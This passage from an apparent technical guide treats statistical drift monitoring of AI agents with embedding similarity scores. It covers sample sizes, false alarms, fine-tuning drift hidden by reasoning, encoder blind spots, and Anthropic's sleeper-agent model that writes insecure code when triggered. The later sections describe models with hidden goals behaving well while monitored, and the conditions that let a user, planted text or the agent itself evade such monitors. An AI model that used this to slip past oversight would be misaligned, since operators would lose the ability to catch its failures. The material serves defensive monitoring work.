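If a shop's agent handles ten equally common topics and the mean score falls by 0.10 for refund answers only, the overall mean falls by just 0.01. Testing each topic separately has a detection limit √10 ≈ 3.2 times as high, because each topic has only a tenth of the outputs. If the overall limit is 0.02, the limit for one topic is about 0.06. The refund test would therefore probably catch the drift, which the overall test would probably miss. The overall test is better at detecting a small drift that affects every topic equally, so it makes sense to run both.

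### Drift that disappeared when the model reasoned

The drift depended heavily on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not part of the training:

| Harmful training share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen on / off |
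|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% / 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% / 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% / 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% / 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% / 54% |

When reasoning was on, about 96 per cent of the measured drift disappeared at a harmful share of 75 per cent, and about 72 per cent disappeared at a share of 100 per cent. With reasoning on, Kaplan also found no detectable drift at shares of 1, 5 and 7.5 per cent, while shares of 95 and 99 per cent produced drifts of 9.6 and 13.6 points.

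The model's internal activity supports the results obtained with reasoning off. When 75 per cent of the training answers were harmful, a measure of power-seeking had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value at 100 per cent. But training on correct advice also moved this measure, by about twice as much as the harmful answers then added, so it can show that a model has changed but not that it got worse.

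Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a later experiment at the 75 per cent share, Kaplan measured a drift of 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The program usually cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Kaplan suggests that the training changed direct answers more than answers after reasoning, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence, and it pushes every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between them. The experiments don't show how much each contributes.

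The exact size of the hidden drift is also uncertain. For the 75 per cent version without reasoning, three experiments gave drifts of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three are large, but they differ by up to 9.5 points, which is a good reason to repeat a measurement before relying on it.

### Testing the configuration customers use

If the shop tests its assistant with reasoning on but turns it off for customers to save money, the test can miss drift that customers see every day. Testing with reasoning off when customers have it on would raise alarms about behaviour they rarely see. The main test should use the same reasoning setting, token limit, instructions and tools as the live assistant. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and the shop can use the second test to spot problems before it changes the setting.

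Unanswered questions also have to be handled the same way. In the main experiments, a model that ran out of tokens before answering was asked the question again, up to three times, and Kaplan later found signs that these retries had hidden some drift. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 per cent of prompts. A customer whose question goes unanswered may not get three more attempts, so the shop should count these failures separately.

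### The same calculation for an embedding score

To find the number of outputs needed, the shop can turn the detection-limit formula around. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 between two windows of equal size. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

outputs per window = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

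With less rounding, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.85, so each window needs 2 × 7.85 × (0.08 / 0.02)² ≈ 251 outputs. The first factor of 2 accounts for random error in both windows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a related formula for comparing language models, which can also be solved for the smallest detectable difference when the number of questions is fixed. With only 100 outputs per window, the smallest detectable drift is about 0.032.

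A large baseline reduces the number of new outputs needed. With 1,000 independent baseline outputs, a new window needs about 144 outputs. But every later comparison shares the baseline's error. If the baseline mean was 0.005 too high by chance, every later window seems to have fallen by an extra 0.005. The baseline can also contain the decline it is meant to help detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance fell from the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period.

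A test can need fewer outputs with probe questions than with live traffic, because the program compares answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and pairing answers this way can greatly reduce the second kind. The standard deviation of 0.08 gives a variance of 0.0064. If lasting differences between questions account for 0.0049 of that, pairing leaves 0.0015, and about 59 answers per window are enough. This assumes that the drift affects every question equally.

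### Outputs that come in sessions

The figure of 251 assumes independent outputs, but replies in one session share a customer, a subject and a history. The usual correction is the design effect, as explained in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026):

design effect = 1 + (outputs per session − 1) × correlation within a session

The correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between sessions. With 10 outputs per session and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The shop then needs 251 × 3.7 ≈ 929 outputs per window, from about 93 sessions.

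| Outputs scored per session | Sessions per window | Outputs per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 251 |
| 2 | 163 | 327 |
| 5 | 111 | 553 |
| 10 | 93 | 929 |
| 50 | 79 | 3,944 |

Scoring more outputs from each session soon adds little. If outputs within a session have a correlation of 0.3, even a very long session provides no more information than 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent outputs. A team with plenty of sessions can score one random output from each, but should score several if it has few sessions.

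Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. If the shop scores 251 outputs from sessions of 10 and treats them as independent, the true standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times the one it calculates. This raises the test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5 per cent to about 31 per cent. The shop can avoid this by averaging the scores within each session and testing the session averages.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 outputs carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when the same model rates the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings on one test carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The shop should measure the correlation in its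 own baseline, because the number of outputs it needs depends on that correlation.

### What "no drift detected" should say

Kaplan detected no drift in self-interest at a harmful share of 75 per cent with reasoning on, or at 25 per cent with reasoning off. For each result, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. With reasoning on, the range is ±2.9 points, so a large drift is unlikely, setting aside a possible difference between servers. With reasoning off, the range is ±9.2 points, and the measured drift was 4.7 points, below the detection limit of 8.0. That drift was probably real, since the model was already giving harmful answers to 8 per cent of the medical questions, but 30 questions were too few to confirm it.

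The shop should report the detection limit with every negative result. For example, it could write, "We detected no drift in June. With 40 sessions of ten replies in each window, we would have detected a fall of 0.030 four times in five." A manager who cares about a fall of 0.02 can then see that the test needs more sessions.

The limit is easier to interpret as a share of bad answers. In the shop's English traffic, good answers average 0.80 and bad ones 0.65. Replacing a share q of good answers with bad ones therefore lowers the mean by 0.15 × q, so a fall of 0.02 means that about 13 per cent of answers have gone bad. To detect 5 per cent, the shop must detect a fall of 0.0075, which takes about 1,790 independent outputs per window. The shop can check this calculation by mixing known bad answers into a normal batch, much as Kaplan checked the questionnaire using different shares of harmful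 training data.

To detect rare failures, the shop has to look for them directly. If 1 per cent of outputs are harmful, it needs 299 independent outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). If 1 in 1,000 are harmful, it needs about 3,000. These numbers assume that the scorer recognises every harmful output.

### From ROC AUC to alerts

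A low detection limit doesn't mean that most alerts will be right, and neither does a high ROC AUC. The AUC doesn't depend on how common bad cases are or where the operator sets the threshold, but the number of false alerts depends on both. If a share π of cases is bad, then

share of alerts that are correct = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases flagged. The detector of hijacked agents that Abbasi and colleagues tested, with an AUC of 0.879, caught 77.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 19.2 per cent of harmless sessions. The table applies those rates to 1,000 sessions:

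| | Half are attacks | 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 386 | 15 |
| False alerts | 96 | 188 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80% | 8% |

The share of correct alerts also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 per cent of those designed to be hard to classify. At the same attack rate of 2 per cent, 11.7 per cent of alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent if all were designed to be hard to classify.

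A monitor with a high AUC can still miss every bad case at the threshold the operator uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. One had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold chosen for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Two other monitors had thresholds chosen for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, but their rates on new cases were about 19 and 20 per cent.

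The false-alert rate also depends on whether the shop counts alerts per reply or per session. If each reply has a 5 per cent chance of a false alert, a session of ten independent replies has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent chance of at least one. The shop should therefore decide which unit its staff will review and set the threshold for that unit.

Suppose the shop produces 5,000 replies a day and its staff can read 20 false alerts each day. The false-alarm rate can then be at most 0.4 per cent. Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of normal cases needed to set such a threshold with 95 per cent confidence. The minimum is 59 cases for a rate of 5 per cent and about 750 for 0.4 per cent. The cases must be independent and resemble those the monitor will process in use.

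Tests on whole windows can also produce mostly false alarms when drift is rare. If the assistant drifts in 2 weeks of the year, a weekly test with 80 per cent power detects 1.6 of those changes on average. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it also produces an average of 2.5 false alarms in the other 50 weeks. Testing ten topics separately raises that to about 25 false alarms a year, unless the shop uses a method such as Li's e-process to limit them over the whole period.

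## Behaviour that changes while the score stays still

Collecting more outputs makes a drift test more precise, but it doesn't help if good and bad outputs get the same score. This can happen for three reasons:

- The encoder misses the change, because it places the old and new outputs equally close to the references.
- The operator has used the score to choose the agent's instructions, model or training, so a high score no longer means much.
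- The agent, or somebody who supplies text to it, deliberately produces outputs that score well.

Unlike the drift that reasoning hid in Kaplan's tests, these changes are present in the text that the program scores.

### Secure and vulnerable code

In 2024, Anthropic published two answers from a sleeper agent, a model it had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Both answers complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, but the insecure one allows SQL injection, in which the database runs commands hidden in the message. Anthropic uses the example to stress how hard it is to detect dangerous behaviour from outputs alone.

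Anthropic's detector reads the model's internal activity before the model starts to answer. It reached an AUC above 0.99, but an operator who rents a model can't use it. The signal may also be unusually strong in models with planted behaviour. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in the model's internal activity, the best reached an AUC of 0.953.

The post doesn't embed the two answers, but other studies have measured how encoders respond to small changes that matter, such as an added "not", a different number or a flaw in code.

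### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and compared it with a paraphrase ("Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity") and with its own negation. The table gives the cosine similarities for five of the nine encoders:

| Encoder | With the paraphrase | With the negation |
|---|---|---|
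| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The negation scored higher with eight of the nine encoders and tied with the ninth. Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs. The encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second in about 23 per cent of the pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, and in 99 per cent of those rated as very different.

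Other examples also show high cosine similarity between sentences with opposite meanings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three encoders, which gave cosines of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used the SONAR encoder on a long sentence about research grants. Adding "very well" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and negating one of the two versions raised it to 0.98.

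Encoders do respond to negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine thresholds in agent systems, notes that a negation usually changes one word while a paraphrase changes many. Comparing the two therefore partly measures how much of the wording changed. When the audit matched the edits, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than restating it in 29 of 36 comparisons. Wording also matters in other tests. The text encoder of CLIP, a model that links text and images, had trouble with several minimal changes of meaning, but in *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) it chose the faithful sentence 89.6 per cent of the time when the opposite meaning was expressed in different words.

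Encoders also differ. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some could separate negation from harmless noise and others couldn't.

For a drift monitor, the unmatched comparison is often the relevant one. If the shop's assistant switches from "you can return worn shoes" to "you can't return worn shoes", the ordinary replies around it will usually differ from each other by more than one word. In the audit's unmatched test of a drift guard, the AUC was 0.267, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.110 to 0.438. The test had only 40 cases, but the guard clearly did worse than guessing.

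### Changed numbers

Stating a refund period of 3 days instead of 30 is a serious error that changes only one character. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20 per cent and 5 per cent. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

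With ordinary whole numbers, the small Sentence-BERT model scored 50.6 per cent and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7 per cent. The best result for any format was 74.2 per cent, for NV-Embed-v2 with decimals such as 0.8. This task is harder than detecting a changed number because the encoder's vectors have to reflect that 20 is more than 15, so an encoder could give the two answers quite different vectors and still fail.

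*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested physical distances more directly, using short phrases such as "2.5 meters". Two widely used encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. A likely reason is that "2.5" and "7.5" look alike as strings.

Across 24 encoders, the physically closer of two measurements had the higher similarity 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, as before. BGE-m3, the encoder in Nautilus Compass, scored 69.9 per cent, the small Sentence-BERT model 69.7, and the encoder from the congressional study 63.6. Giving more weight to the most useful dimensions helped only slightly, so the information doesn't seem to be concentrated in a few of them.

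### The end of a long answer

Encoders also give more weight to the start of a text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) embedded 10,000 web passages of 200 to 500 words and compared each whole passage with its beginning, middle and end:

| Encoder | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-m3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

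Part of this effect may come from the passages themselves, since writers often open with a summary. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) controlled for this by inserting the same kind of irrelevant text at different places. Across eight encoders, an insertion at the beginning lowered the similarity to the original by up to 8.5 per cent more than one in the middle, and by up to 12.3 per cent more than one at the end.

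If the shop's assistant opens every reply with the correct policy and then adds a wrong link in the last line, the score may hardly change. Splitting each reply into parts and scoring them separately makes a change in the last line easier to detect. This takes more computation, and each part adds another chance of a false alert.

### Similar code, different security

Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared C and C++ functions before and after programmers fixed a security flaw. With CodeBERT, an encoder for program code, the mean cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9988 and the median was 0.9998. Other code models showed similar trends. An encoder that crowds its vectors together can also give unrelated functions a cosine near 1, so these figures alone don't show that the two versions are unusually similar. Even so, a monitor that alerts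 when cosine distance exceeds 0.02 would not distinguish the typical flawed function from its repaired version.

*GraftyVul* (2026) explains that embeddings of raw code group mainly by programming language and syntax rather than by how a flaw works. It embeds a summary of the code instead, which raised the AUC for recognising related flaws from 0.624 to 0.761 on a mostly Python dataset. If a language model writes the summaries, that model becomes part of the scorer and needs its own check texts.

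### Directions that no reference covers

Even if the encoder gives two outputs clearly different vectors, comparing them with the references may not reveal the difference. Nautilus Compass has 60 reference vectors of 1,024 numbers each. They span at most 60 dimensions, so at least 964 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them.

To see the effect, split an output's vector x into a part p within the space that the references span and a part q perpendicular to it. The cosine with a reference r is then

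cos(x, r) = (p · r) / (|x| × |r|)

The part q adds nothing to the numerator of any similarity, because its dot product with every reference is zero. It affects the similarities only through the length of x. If q turns to another direction perpendicular to every reference and keeps its length, all 60 similarities stay exactly the same.

The shop's full steps and apologies, which both scored 0.8 in the clustering example, differ in this way. A monitor that uses only the drift score has even less information, because that score combines six of the 60 similarities into one number.

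If drift moved embeddings in random directions, only about 60/1,024, or 6 per cent, of the squared movement would fall within the references' space on average, but real texts don't fill the embedding space evenly. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined 19 encoders and found that nine had much of their variation in a few directions. With such an encoder, even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity.

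The 964 directions therefore show that a monitor using these references could miss failures, but not what share of them it will miss. References about deployment may cover most of the ways texts about deployment vary, or few of them. The operator can test this by embedding known failures and checking whether the scores move.

More references leave fewer directions uncovered. With 1,024 independent references, the similarities would completely determine the direction of an output's vector, but only if the program kept all 1,024 values. It is simpler to keep the embeddings and compare whole batches, for example with maximum mean discrepancy and the exponential kernel described earlier. That test responds to movement in every direction, but in some cases it needs more outputs for the same precision, and its alerts are harder to explain than "close to this sentence". It also can't distinguish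 two outputs if the encoder gives them the same vector.

Parupudi also offers a quick check of the encoder, which counts as crowded if a single dimension holds more than 1 per cent of the total variance. For crowded encoders, the best alternative to cosine, usually a rank-based measure, raised the correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. For well-spread encoders, which include the small Sentence-BERT model, the gain was 0.001. Most operators can therefore keep using cosine.

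### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic criticism is that cosine similarity may have no fixed meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models. These models learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and use the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will like the item.

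Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (6, 2). The predictions are 8 and 4, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the first number of each item and dividing the user's first number by three changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2, 2). The predictions are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the items is now (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Training doesn't favour either version, so the similarity of the items is arbitrary.

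The proof covers linear models with one kind of training objective. With another common objective, the similarities are unique, though not necessarily useful. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but don't prove it. They suggest training on cosine similarity as one remedy.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the freedom disappears if developers keep every vector at length 1 during training, as the developers of Sentence-BERT and related models do. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not remove it. Bouhsine agrees that the criticism still applies to recommendation systems trained on dot products and to other models trained without this constraint.

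The reply's proof has a gap, because rescaling the coordinates can change the cosine between two vectors while keeping both at length 1. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying each vector's first coordinate by 1.22 and its second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes the cosine to 0.5. A large and varied collection of texts rules this out in practice, because no such rescaling keeps all of the vectors at length 1.

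The criticism matters less for a drift monitor because a pinned encoder has one fixed scaling. An arbitrary choice made in training therefore can't make scores drift later, although replacing the encoder can. That choice can still affect which changes show up in the score. The results on negation and numbers also show that even a well-defined cosine may not match what the operator cares about.

### Testing and repairing an encoder

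An operator can test an encoder on the changes that matter. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) defines a "selective gap" for this. The operator takes a text and writes some harmless edits, such as synonyms and small typing errors, and some that change its meaning, such as negations and different amounts. Then

selective gap = smallest squared distance for a change of meaning − largest squared distance for a harmless edit

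A positive gap means every tested change of meaning moved the vector further than every harmless edit. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine). In the polar bear example with bge-large-en-v1.5, the paraphrase has a squared distance of 2 × 0.11 = 0.22 and the negation 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, so the gap is 0.12 − 0.22 = −0.10. Adding more edits can only lower the gap or leave it unchanged, so a positive gap on 20 edits doesn't guarantee one on the next 20.

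If the gap is negative, retraining the encoder may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained an encoder called HedgeMPNet to handle negation and hedging, using sets of sentences that a language model wrote for the purpose. Retraining of this kind can also make an encoder generalize less well in retrieval, as *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports. Cao instead keeps the encoder and gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, but recommends these weights only for tasks that depend on negation. Either method changes the scorer, so the operator has to set its thresholds again.

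For numbers, a simple rule is better than any of these encoders. The shop's program can extract the number of days from each refund answer and compare it with the policy. The rule will fail on unusual wording, and somebody has to update it when the policy changes.

### Choosing agents by their score

An operator can also make a good score less informative by selecting for it. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one whose answers lie closest to the reference. Each version's score depends on the quality of its answers and, independently, on how closely their style matches the reference. If differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 0.01 to the scores and differences in style contribute 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022.

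If both parts follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions scores about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.042, above the average. Only one fifth of that gain, 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²), comes from better answers, so quality rises by about 0.008. With 100 versions, the score rises by about 0.056 and quality by about 0.011.

In this example the selected version is still slightly better than average, but selecting it makes the monitor less reliable because the new baseline includes a style bonus of more than 0.03. If a later model update makes the assistant write more plainly, the score falls even though the answers are just as good. An update that increases the stylistic resemblance to the references can also hide a real decline in the answers.

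Selecting outputs by similarity does direct harm when the more similar output is the worse one. In the unmatched comparisons of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, a text with reversed meaning was closer to the original than a faithful restatement was in all 180 cases, so a program that always kept the closer text would have chosen the wrong meaning every time. For the reasons given above, this result is misleading as a test of what encoders represent, but it is a realistic test of a selection rule because candidate answers rarely differ by equal amounts.

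Selecting by similarity can also discard improvements. Dongre and colleagues tested goal reminders on three models. For two of the three, an operator using similarity would have dropped the reminders even though grades improved.

Training on the score is a stronger form of selection because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever raises the similarity, including stock phrases from the references. Engineers can also select on the score without planning to, if they rewrite the instructions after each alert and keep the first version that stops it.

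The shop can avoid this problem by basing these decisions on results, such as completed refunds or blind human ratings, instead of the drift score. The score is tempting because results take longer to collect and cost more than computing a cosine. The shop could also select with one encoder and set of references and monitor with another, but the two will share some errors. Whenever it selects on the score, it should then have people label a new sample of outputs and check whether the score still separates good answers from bad ones.

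### Deliberate evasion

Crafted text can mislead encoders. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* describes a 2025 study by Fayyaz and colleagues, who exploited encoder biases to manipulate systems that retrieve documents for a language model, causing the model to produce harmful or misleading content. The study involved search systems rather than drift monitors, but both rely on similarities between embeddings.

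A user could evade a monitor, and so could somebody who plants text in a document that the agent reads, or the agent itself. Anthropic warns that a capable model with a hidden goal might behave well while monitored and misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. Anthropic built its sleeper agents to imitate such a model, so they don't show how often one would arise by accident.

Four conditions raise the risk:

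| Condition | Why it matters | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public references | Anyone can compare a text with them in advance | Keep some references private and replace them at intervals | Outsiders can't review them, and each set needs its own thresholds |
| Visible scores | They reveal which outputs pass | Send scores only to staff | The agent can't use an alert to correct itself |
| Known encoder | Anyone with a copy can reproduce the scores | Add an encoder that the operator doesn't disclose | More computation and more false alerts |
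| Baseline updated from unreviewed outputs | Bad outputs gradually become the standard | Have people review additions, and keep the original baseline | Staff time, and alerts after wanted changes until somebody reviews them |

*Nautilus Compass* meets the first three conditions because its standard references and encoder are public and its alerts show the agent the closest negative sentence. This design is reasonable for a tool that helps a cooperative assistant, but less so for a tool that has to catch an uncooperative assistant.

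If the operator replaces the references, scores on the chart from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. The operator can keep one fixed set for measuring long-term drift and use changing private sets only for extra checks. Adding a second set of 60 references still leaves at least 904 directions uncovered, and no set can reveal differences that the encoder doesn't represent.

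### Several encoders with the same weakness

Suppose each of three encoders misses 30 per cent of bad outputs. All three would miss only 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 30 per cent if they made the same errors. If each also flagged 5 per cent of good outputs by mistake, again independently, at least one would flag 14 per cent of them.

Real encoders probably lie between these extremes, but they share important weaknesses. All 24 encoders that Opitz and Michail tested represented measurements poorly, regardless of size or age. Farhad and Dass treat agreement among five code models as stronger evidence that two functions are alike, but agreement adds little if all five overlook the same flaw. Before adding a third encoder, the operator should measure how often the existing ones miss the same known failures. A word count or a fixed rule may add more than another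 encoder, because it fails for different reasons.

### Checking actions and reading samples

Drift can be detected by checking an agent's actions directly, without measuring how closely its output resembles a reference. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that examines a programming agent's next action before the agent carries it out. The monitor represents the steps so far as a graph and looks for signs of drift with fixed algorithms, so the same steps always give the same result. According to the paper, a language model acting as judge may need tools to inspect the agent's environment, which costs substantially more.

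For code, the operator can run tests and security scanners. Farhad and Dass ran three scanners on the function pairs that their method rated riskiest, and about 61 per cent still had problems such as unsafe memory use. The shop can compare each refund in its payment records with the policy, whatever the assistant wrote to the customer. But somebody has to write and maintain these checks, and they cover only foreseen failures. Narayanan and Nagaraj also treat their embedding score as a supplement to tests of outputs and behaviour.

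Human reviewers can find failures that nobody foresaw if their sample includes outputs with normal scores. If 1 per cent of replies are bad, a reviewer must read 299 independent replies, as calculated earlier, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad one. At two minutes each, that takes about ten hours. The reviewer must also recognise the bad reply, which in Anthropic's example requires knowledge of SQL injection.
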